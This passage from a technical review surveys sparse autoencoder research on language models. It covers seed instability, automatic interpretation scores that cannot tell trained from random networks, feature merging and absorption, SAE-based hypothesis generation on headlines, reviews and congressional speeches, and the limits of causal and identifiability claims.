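Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that this can happen by simulating data from 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a typical direction learned for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The spark condition explains the difference, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

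The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable directions from one SAE spanned much the same subspace as those from another, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on others. But the subspace was large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the total, compared with 80% for the stable directions. Two subspaces of that size must overlap considerably, so the agreement is less striking than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

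Peng and colleagues also dispute that circles and other curved shapes are evidence against atoms. They show that such shapes can arise from correlations between when individual features are active, and that small sets of SAE features reproduce them for dates and colours. Limited capacity probably explains some of the instability as well. If a dictionary has room for only some of many rare concepts, which ones it includes may depend on chance, and the subspace they share may not correspond to anything in particular.

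The claim that models have no true features therefore seems too strong for the common features that recur across seeds. Subspaces are a plausible but unproven explanation for part of the rest. To test this explanation, researchers would have to divide the large shared subspace into smaller ones, such as a plane for hue, and check that the same ones recur across seeds. They could then remove the hue plane from the model's activations. If the plane is a real unit, the model should lose its ability to use hue and little else, regardless of which directions a particular SAE learned within the plane.

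## Readable features from untrained networks and wrongly set sparsity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature can be easy to describe even if it appears in only one training run or comes from a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

### How language models describe and score features

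An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to describe them, a procedure called automatic interpretation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give a typical version:

1. Collect up to 15 passages in which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
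3. Collect 50 passages that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random passages that don't.
4. Give a second model the description and ask it which of these 100 passages activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, particular words in each passage are marked, and the task is to decide whether they fit the description. In an example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the description concerns positions in American football, so marking "tight end" would be correct and marking "about" would not.

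Description scores are repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE five times and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But repeatable scores can still measure the wrong thing, and Chanin could not check these against known features because the synthetic data with known features contains no language to describe.

### Similar scores from random weights

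In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions and a control. In the table, embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

| Version | What is random | Fuzzing scores | Tokens that activate a typical feature |
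|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | High | More varied in later layers |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, with the mean and variance of each matrix preserved | Similar to trained in larger models | One or a few |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except the embeddings | Similar to trained in larger models | One or a few |
| Initial | All weights, as they were before training | Similar to trained in larger models | One or a few |
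| Control | Each occurrence of a token gets a new random input vector; the weights are the trained ones | Near chance | Many |

They scored 100 features from each SAE. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, but this gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar between random and trained models. Description scores depended little on the quality of the SAE. On the model with a billion parameters, very small SAEs with four active features reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar description scores.

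Individual features suggest why the averages are so uninformative. In the largest model with random weights, one feature responded to the word "record" and scored 0.969. In the trained model, a feature whose printed examples all mention Procter & Gamble scored 0.713 with a description that refers only to fragments of words. The score depends on the description as well as the feature, and even a wrong description can score well. One feature from a random network scored 0.926 with a description about the fragment "ol", although its printed examples all contain "unted", as in "haunted", perhaps because the description also mentions that the fragment often comes at the end of a word.

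Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from random networks. For each feature, they calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t in its top examples, and then the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ.

A feature's token entropy is 0 if it responds to a single token and increases as its activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone doesn't indicate learning, since the control had it too. But only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. For example, one feature responded to parts of surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, and scored 0.900 for how well it matched its description.

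### Are they real features of the text?

One reply is that features from a random network may be real features of the text, which the network merely passes on. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz. After multiplication by a random matrix W, it becomes

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the code z is the same, so an SAE could find the same features in the output. Heap and colleagues make this argument for a single matrix and show in a small example that it holds approximately for a nonlinear network.

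They also found some evidence for another explanation, that random networks create sparsity themselves. When they passed unstructured Gaussian inputs through a small random network, the outputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely as the outputs from sparse inputs. But this can't fully explain the readable features, because scores fell to near chance in the control, which kept the trained network and removed only the consistent link between tokens and vectors. The readable features must therefore depend on information from the text.

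If the reply is right about "record", the feature isn't evidence of what the model learned. It could still be useful for sorting documents, because the word does recur in the text. The difference is clearer in board games, because useful concepts in chess don't correspond to single input tokens. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess models than from random ones.

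### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and made parts of the SAE random instead. One baseline fixed the dictionary's directions at their random starting values, and another did the same for the encoder. A third, called soft-frozen, let each dictionary direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at least 0.8. The table gives results for about 160 to 320 active features. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between inputs.

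| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen dictionary | Frozen dictionary | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, JumpReLU | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average description score, BatchTopK | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | Only about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature, BatchTopK | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others, BatchTopK | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

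Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen baseline, which is far from random. It lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its starting value, which is a cosine of 0.8. A direction that starts at s, perpendicular to a real feature f, can move to 0.8s + 0.6f. This has a cosine of 0.6 with f, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The strictly frozen baselines were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. They identified concepts well, but that test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and some will match by chance.

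Other tasks separate learned features from random ones more clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match corresponding items, such as statements in formal mathematics. Learned features beat a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random dictionary did worse than the original activations on every task. So the random baselines cast more doubt on particular tests than on SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues present them the same way.

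### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the three other types recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. All four types explained about 71% of the variance.

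*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test of this kind, with correlated features and features that imply others. In it, SAEs with a more powerful, step-by-step encoder improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features. This may help explain why the five-step encoder in the previous section reconstructed Pythia's activations best but did not make the features more consistent.

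### How too few active features merge concepts

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an SAE also learns different features when it is allowed to use the wrong number of them for each input. Researchers, however, often treat this number as a free choice between simpler codes and better reconstruction.

Suppose a model has perpendicular directions m for music and j for jazz. Only music is active in 40% of texts, both are active in another 40%, and neither is active in the remaining 20%. Each active feature has strength 1, and the SAE is allowed to use only one direction per text.

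1. With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs the texts about other music perfectly. For a jazz text, m + j, it has to leave out one of the two features, which gives a squared error of 1.
2. If the music direction turns towards jazz, to (0.6m + 0.4j)/√0.52, it captures most of both features in a jazz text. The error there falls to 0.08.
3. The same direction now adds some jazz to the other music texts, where the error rises from 0 to 0.31.
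4. The gain is larger than the loss, so training favours the merged direction.

| Dictionary | Error, other music | Error, jazz | Average over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and j | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Merged direction and j | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| m and (m + j)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows follow Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, which keeps the jazz direction fixed. If that direction can move too, the dictionary in the last row reconstructs every text perfectly using one feature per text.

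A description score would not reveal that the direction in the second row is merged. The direction is active on exactly the texts about music, so "music" would be a perfect description, but using the direction to steer the model towards music would also add jazz.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for SAEs without bias terms. Suppose features i and k, with strengths aᵢ and aₖ, are both active, but the SAE can represent only i. Adding a small amount ε of feature k's direction to the SAE's direction for i reduces the squared error on such inputs by about 2εaᵢaₖ. It increases the error on other inputs only in proportion to ε², so a small enough ε always reduces the total error. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

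One simulation had five features, with two active on average. The SAE started at the correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active features on average. When one feature tended to appear with the other four, the SAE mixed some of it into each of their directions. When that feature tended to be absent while the others were present, the SAE subtracted some of it from their directions. Uncorrelated features did not mix, although the proof implies that they should. The bias terms may explain this, since they can supply the average amount of an omitted feature.

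A larger simulation had 50 features, with 11 active on average. When only five active features were allowed, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary, so a researcher choosing the lower error would have rejected the correct dictionary. Allowing 18 also produced mixed features, though many remained correct. Starting with too many active features and reducing the number to 11 during training recovered the correct features, but starting with too few left many features wrong.

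For real language models, nobody knows the correct number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions, which rises when many directions contain some of the same feature. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when SAEs had fewer than about 200 active features. SAEs with close to 200 were also best at identifying known concepts from a few features. Most publicly available SAEs use fewer than 100.

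This is reasonable evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but the estimate of 200 active features is rough. In one layer of Gemma, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range above 200. The best number may also differ between features, since some directions seemed less mixed at 750 than at 200 and others seemed more mixed.

### A feature for S that misses "short"

The last row of the table shows feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The music feature no longer responds to jazz, because the jazz feature already includes the music direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that a sparsity penalty can cause this whenever one feature implies another, because absorption reduces the number of active features without making the reconstruction worse.

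A feature in Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words starting with S, but it missed "short", which activated a separate feature for that word. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. When researchers removed the "short" feature's component in that direction, switching the feature off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

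Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Description scores can easily miss it, because 50 random passages may contain none of the exceptions. This matters most if someone relies on a feature to detect every case of, for example, deceptive behaviour.

### Which test supports which claim

| Claim | Relevant test | How a feature can pass while the claim remains doubtful |
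|---|---|---|
| People can understand the feature | Description score on new text | The test passages miss the exceptions |
| The method and data determine the feature | Agreement across seeds, in both directions and codes | Runs share a starting point |
| The method finds features that exist | Recovery of planted features | Real activations are unlike the synthetic data |
| The feature reflects what the model learned | Comparison with an untrained model | The untrained model is too different in other ways, such as the scale of its weights |

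Readability and uniqueness are related, since Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more seeds had higher description scores on average. But features that recur across seeds can still be wrong. If an SAE is allowed too few active features at once, the training objective favors merging features in every run, so different runs could learn the same wrong dictionary.

Comparing directions alone can exaggerate how well SAEs agree. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes a check that shuffles the codes but leaves every direction unchanged, so the matched directions have a cosine similarity of 1 even though the features respond to different inputs. It also uses SAEs with random dictionaries as a control to see how often features pass its test without being learned counterparts.

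None of these tests establishes what a feature does inside the model. Joshi and colleagues point out that a description that correctly predicts when a feature is active doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role. The experiment on "short" did test for a causal role, by switching the feature off and measuring the effect on the model's answer.

Comparisons with untrained models also usually average over many features. To support a claim about one feature, a researcher could check whether an SAE trained on the random network has a feature that responds to the same passages. Such an SAE would probably have a counterpart to the "record" feature but not to the surname feature.

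## Features used to propose hypotheses about text

A feature that changes with the random seed can still suggest a true hypothesis. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use SAE features to suggest what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines people click. They then test each hypothesis on new texts without the SAE.

### From a feature to a hypothesis

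Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts with texts whose outcomes are known.

1. An embedding model turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and a TopK SAE learns to rebuild them from a few active features. These SAEs are small, with roughly a thousand features.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the features. It includes a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, which the researchers adjust until exactly 20 features remain.
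3. GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate a feature strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best separates a larger set of examples.
4. GPT-4o-mini reads texts that played no part in the earlier steps and marks which descriptions fit each one. A second regression predicts the outcome from these marks alone.

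One description was "mentions being surprised or shocked", and the hypothesis was that such headlines get more clicks. A hypothesis counted as confirmed if its coefficient in the second regression had a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20, the number of hypotheses.

Movva and colleagues also prove that a good description of a predictive feature must itself be predictive. Let Z record whether the feature is active, Ẑ whether the text fits the description, and Y the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictiveness of Z is

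S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|,

and S(Ẑ) is defined in the same way. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)).

Precision is how often a text that fits the description activates the feature, and recall is how often a text that activates the feature fits the description. The result holds for any feature from any training run, so it doesn't depend on uniqueness.

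The guarantee is weak in practice. The descriptions had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84. If precision and recall were both 0.84, the right side would be at least 0.16. Of the 15 confirmed headline hypotheses, 14 had effects no larger than that. The evidence for a hypothesis therefore has to come from the test on new texts.

### Results on headlines, reviews and speeches

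The headlines came from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. One task was to predict which of two headlines had the higher click rate. The other two were to predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews on Yelp and the party of speakers in the US Congress of 2005–07. For the final test, the researchers set aside about 4,400 pairs of headlines, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speech excerpts.

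HypotheSAEs was compared with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's neurons. HypoGeniC uses a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples and improves them by trial and error. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset.

| Method | Confirmed, headlines | Confirmed, reviews | Confirmed, speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost and time on speeches |
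|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02, 10 hours |

NLParam and HypoGeniC require a lot of computation because a language model has to check their hypotheses against every training text. To limit this computation, the researchers gave these methods only 20,000 examples from each of the two larger datasets. The smaller samples may explain part of HypotheSAEs' lead on those datasets, but its lead was largest on headlines, where all the methods had the full training set.

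The number of confirmed hypotheses overstates the number of separate discoveries. Six of the 15 confirmed hypotheses about reviews concern poor service or the behaviour of staff. Still, the hypotheses seem useful. Three researchers rated those about headlines and speeches, and judged 23 of the 30 confirmed ones both helpful and interpretable. BERTopic had the next highest number of such hypotheses, with seven.

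Many of the hypotheses also add to earlier research. A previous study had listed 300 phrases that distinguish the two parties, such as "oil companies" for Democrats. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about the speeches and confirmed 33, of which 28 still predicted party after they controlled for the phrases. One hypothesis was that Democrats criticise oil companies, which is more informative than the phrase alone.

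The researchers also ran their method without an SAE. They confirmed 30 of 60 hypotheses using the raw coordinates of the embeddings and 23 using principal components. The hypotheses from all three versions predicted the outcomes almost equally well overall (average scores of 0.72 for the SAE, 0.71 for raw coordinates and 0.70 for principal components). But the average F1 score of the descriptions was 0.84 for SAE features and 0.55 for the other two. The SAE's main advantage was that its features were easier to put into words. The choice of axes therefore matters for proposing hypotheses, even if several choices would work.

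### Why the source of a hypothesis need not be unique

The argument from identifiability applies to the claim that the data favour one set of features over its rivals. A hypothesis about which headlines get more clicks doesn't involve that claim. Suppose one SAE suggests that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks, and an SAE trained with another seed suggests that headlines mentioning embarrassment do. Both hypotheses can be true, and evidence for one doesn't count against the other. The evidence for each would be the same if a journalist had suggested it.

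*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) adds that once somebody has named a concept, researchers can label the texts for it directly and no longer need the SAE's activations. If a feature responds to only some of the headlines that mention surprise, that doesn't affect the measurement, because researchers use the labels to measure surprise.

Hypotheses have to be tested on new texts. Among 1,000 meaningless features, about 50 would have p-values below 0.05 in the training data by chance. Testing 20 false hypotheses on new texts with a threshold of 0.0025 would produce only 0.05 false confirmations on average. The threshold has to account for every hypothesis tested. Someone who trained SAEs with ten seeds and tested 200 hypotheses in total would need a threshold of 0.00025 to keep the same average.

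The test also depends on the labels. If GPT-4o-mini tends to mark any sensational headline as mentioning surprise, the confirmed relationship may be with sensationalism. Comparing a sample of its labels with human ones would help detect this.

### What is lost without uniqueness

A list of confirmed hypotheses may be far from complete. Paulo and Belrose found readable features in some runs that were missing from others, so a single SAE may lack a concept that predicts clicks. For example, if a relevant feature appeared in 30% of runs, a single run would usually miss it, while five independent runs would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including it at least once. Seeds may matter less in HypotheSAEs, which uses small SAEs, because these tend to share more of their features across runs. Even so, a concept's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

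Comparing studies is also hard. Suppose one team analyses headlines from 2015 and reports that surprise attracts clicks, while another analyses headlines from 2025 and reports that embarrassment does. Readers may have changed, or the two SAEs may have learned different features. The teams could find out by testing both written hypotheses on both sets of headlines. Studies could also use the same SAE. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses features from an SAE already trained on an outside collection of text. Studies that share such an SAE can compare their results feature by feature, but the comparison depends on a convention, as when we set σ = 1 for the simulated coin.

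Finally, the researchers can't claim to have found the texts' natural categories. Movva and colleagues explain that an SAE with 16 features might have one for reviews that mention price, while an SAE with 32 might have separate features for high and low prices. The number of features can therefore change which hypotheses they find. If complaints about high prices and praise for low ones cancel out, the single price feature won't predict the rating, but both narrower features would. They choose the size whose features best predict the outcome on validation data, so the categories depend on the outcome as well as on the texts.

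Even useful hypotheses can be too broad or too narrow. In one test, the researchers labelled Wikipedia articles by whether they belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether HypotheSAEs could recover the topics. It recovered two exactly. For a third, roads in the north-eastern United States, it proposed the narrower topic of New York State routes.

### The pragmatic case for SAEs

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that researchers could not have specified in advance. For known concepts, simpler methods often work better. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform those trained on the model's own activations across 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model include a given concept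 in its answers. But researchers have to choose a concept before using these simpler methods, so the methods don't help someone who hasn't thought of surprise, for example, as a possible explanation.

The same approach can suggest hypotheses about language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used SAE features to find differences between models' responses. One hypothesis was that GPT-OSS-120B presents information in tables more often than a Qwen model does, which anyone can check by counting tables. Lindsey and colleagues, using a method closely related to SAEs, found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before a model began writing a line of verse that ended in that word. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, which they confirmed by intervening on it.

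Using features to propose hypotheses about text fits Paulo and Belrose's view that SAE features are a pragmatically useful decomposition, since each decomposition may suggest different true hypotheses.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Nanda and colleagues, takes a similar attitude to interpretability as a whole. It describes how the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks, and recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for researchers' ultimate goals. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, and developing new ones only if these fail. The comparisons by Movva and colleagues follow much of this advice, since they include simpler methods and versions without an SAE. Success in such a comparison is more informative than accurate reconstruction of activations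 or readable features, because an SAE can do well on both and still fail the comparison.

Whether uniqueness matters depends on more than whether the concepts are already known. Peng, Movva and colleagues also propose using SAEs to search for undesirable behaviour in language models. One confirmed example would be valuable regardless of the seed used to train the SAE. But if the search found nothing, completeness would matter a great deal, and a single SAE could offer little reassurance that the behaviour was absent.

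### When success on one task supports a wider claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues object that success on one task supports a wider claim only if it rules out rival explanations. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that classifiers based on SAE features fail when the data change. They argue that the training data had not determined which features would generalise.

For example, one confirmed hypothesis was that speeches in Congress containing "I ask unanimous consent" were more likely to come from Republicans. The more plausible explanation is that the majority party manages the business of Congress, and Republicans held the majority in both chambers throughout 2005–07. The other is that Republicans prefer the phrase. Both explanations fit the held-out speeches equally well, but they lead to different predictions for a Congress with a Democratic majority.

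*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to let researchers control for other variables when they select features. However, no control could separate party from majority status in these speeches because every Republican belonged to the majority, so the researchers would need speeches from another Congress.

A unique feature would not have helped either, because the phrase itself is already clear, but we can't tell from the data why it predicts party. Joshi and colleagues' objection is therefore persuasive as a requirement on the conclusions people draw, but it doesn't follow that every useful feature has to be unique.

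### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues use three levels of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims to evidence. The table applies these levels to a sentiment feature inside a language model.

| Level | Question | Relevant evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the feature predict whether a review is positive? | A classifier's accuracy on new reviews | Whether the model uses the feature |
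| Intervention | Does changing the feature change the tone of the model's replies? | The average effect of changing it across many prompts | Whether other parts of the model could have the same effect, and whether it works on other kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular reply have been negative if the feature had been inactive? | The reply in that case, with everything else that influenced it held fixed | Whether the same is true of other replies |

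Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are especially hard to support because they require a model of which influences to hold fixed. This may be too pessimistic for simple edits to a network, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random choices, change only one feature, and see what the network would have written. It is harder to show that the edit changed only sentiment, and not also the topic or politeness.

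Upworthy randomly chose which headline each reader saw, so it could measure the effect of one whole headline compared with another. But nobody randomised whether a headline mentioned surprise, and headlines that do may also be more emotional. The final regression controls only for the other 19 hypotheses. So when Movva and colleagues write that situations evoking embarrassment increase clicks, they are basing a causal claim on an association. An experimenter could test the claim by writing pairs of headlines that differ in whether they describe such a situation and as little as possible otherwise.

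### How often claims go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers about the internal workings of models. They compared the level of evidence each method could provide with the level implied by the claim's wording. For example, they counted training a classifier on activations as evidence of association, but treated the verb "encodes" as a counterfactual claim. The wording was stronger than the method in 53.5% of claims (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't explain it.

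This percentage depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a classifier can extract the information, and "the circuit" may mean only the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims that rested on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. They also ignored hedges, treating "may encode" as "encodes".

Language models did the classifying, and seven of them agreed only moderately about the wording, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, not at random. The review is reasonable evidence that readers could often take a claim to be stronger than its support, but not that half of the findings are wrong. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it that way.

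### How much identifiability a task needs

Different tasks can tolerate different amounts of ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for each of three tasks.

| Task | What may differ between equally good solutions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two groups | Any invertible linear map, possibly with a shift | A flat boundary between the groups stays flat |
| Steering a model towards a concept | Mixing within a group of related features, but not between groups | The whole group can represent the concept |
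| Editing one piece of knowledge | Only the order of the features and a separate rescaling of each | The edit must change one element and leave the rest alone |

They present these requirements as a starting point and ask which are sufficient in practice. Steering may sometimes need more than the table suggests. For example, if politeness and formality belong to the same group, someone who wants polite but informal replies still has to separate them.

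By the same reasoning, features used to generate hypotheses for a separate test don't need to be identified up to any particular equivalence class. They only have to be easy to describe, and some of them have to predict the outcome.

### What can be recovered and what exists

Joshi and colleagues hold that identifiability concerns what someone can recover from the interactions available to them, not what exists. In their view, asking for identifiability does not presuppose that a model has one true set of features. Their example is a pair of iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does.

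Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, nobody can separate them using that dataset alone. Texts in which they vary independently might make this possible, even with the same model. Speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority would likewise help separate the effects of party and majority status.

On this view, even someone who doubts that there is a single list of true features can ask which distinctions the evidence supports. The answer may depend on whether a researcher can only read a model's outputs or can also change its activations, so a claim that a feature is identifiable needs to state which observations and interventions it assumes.
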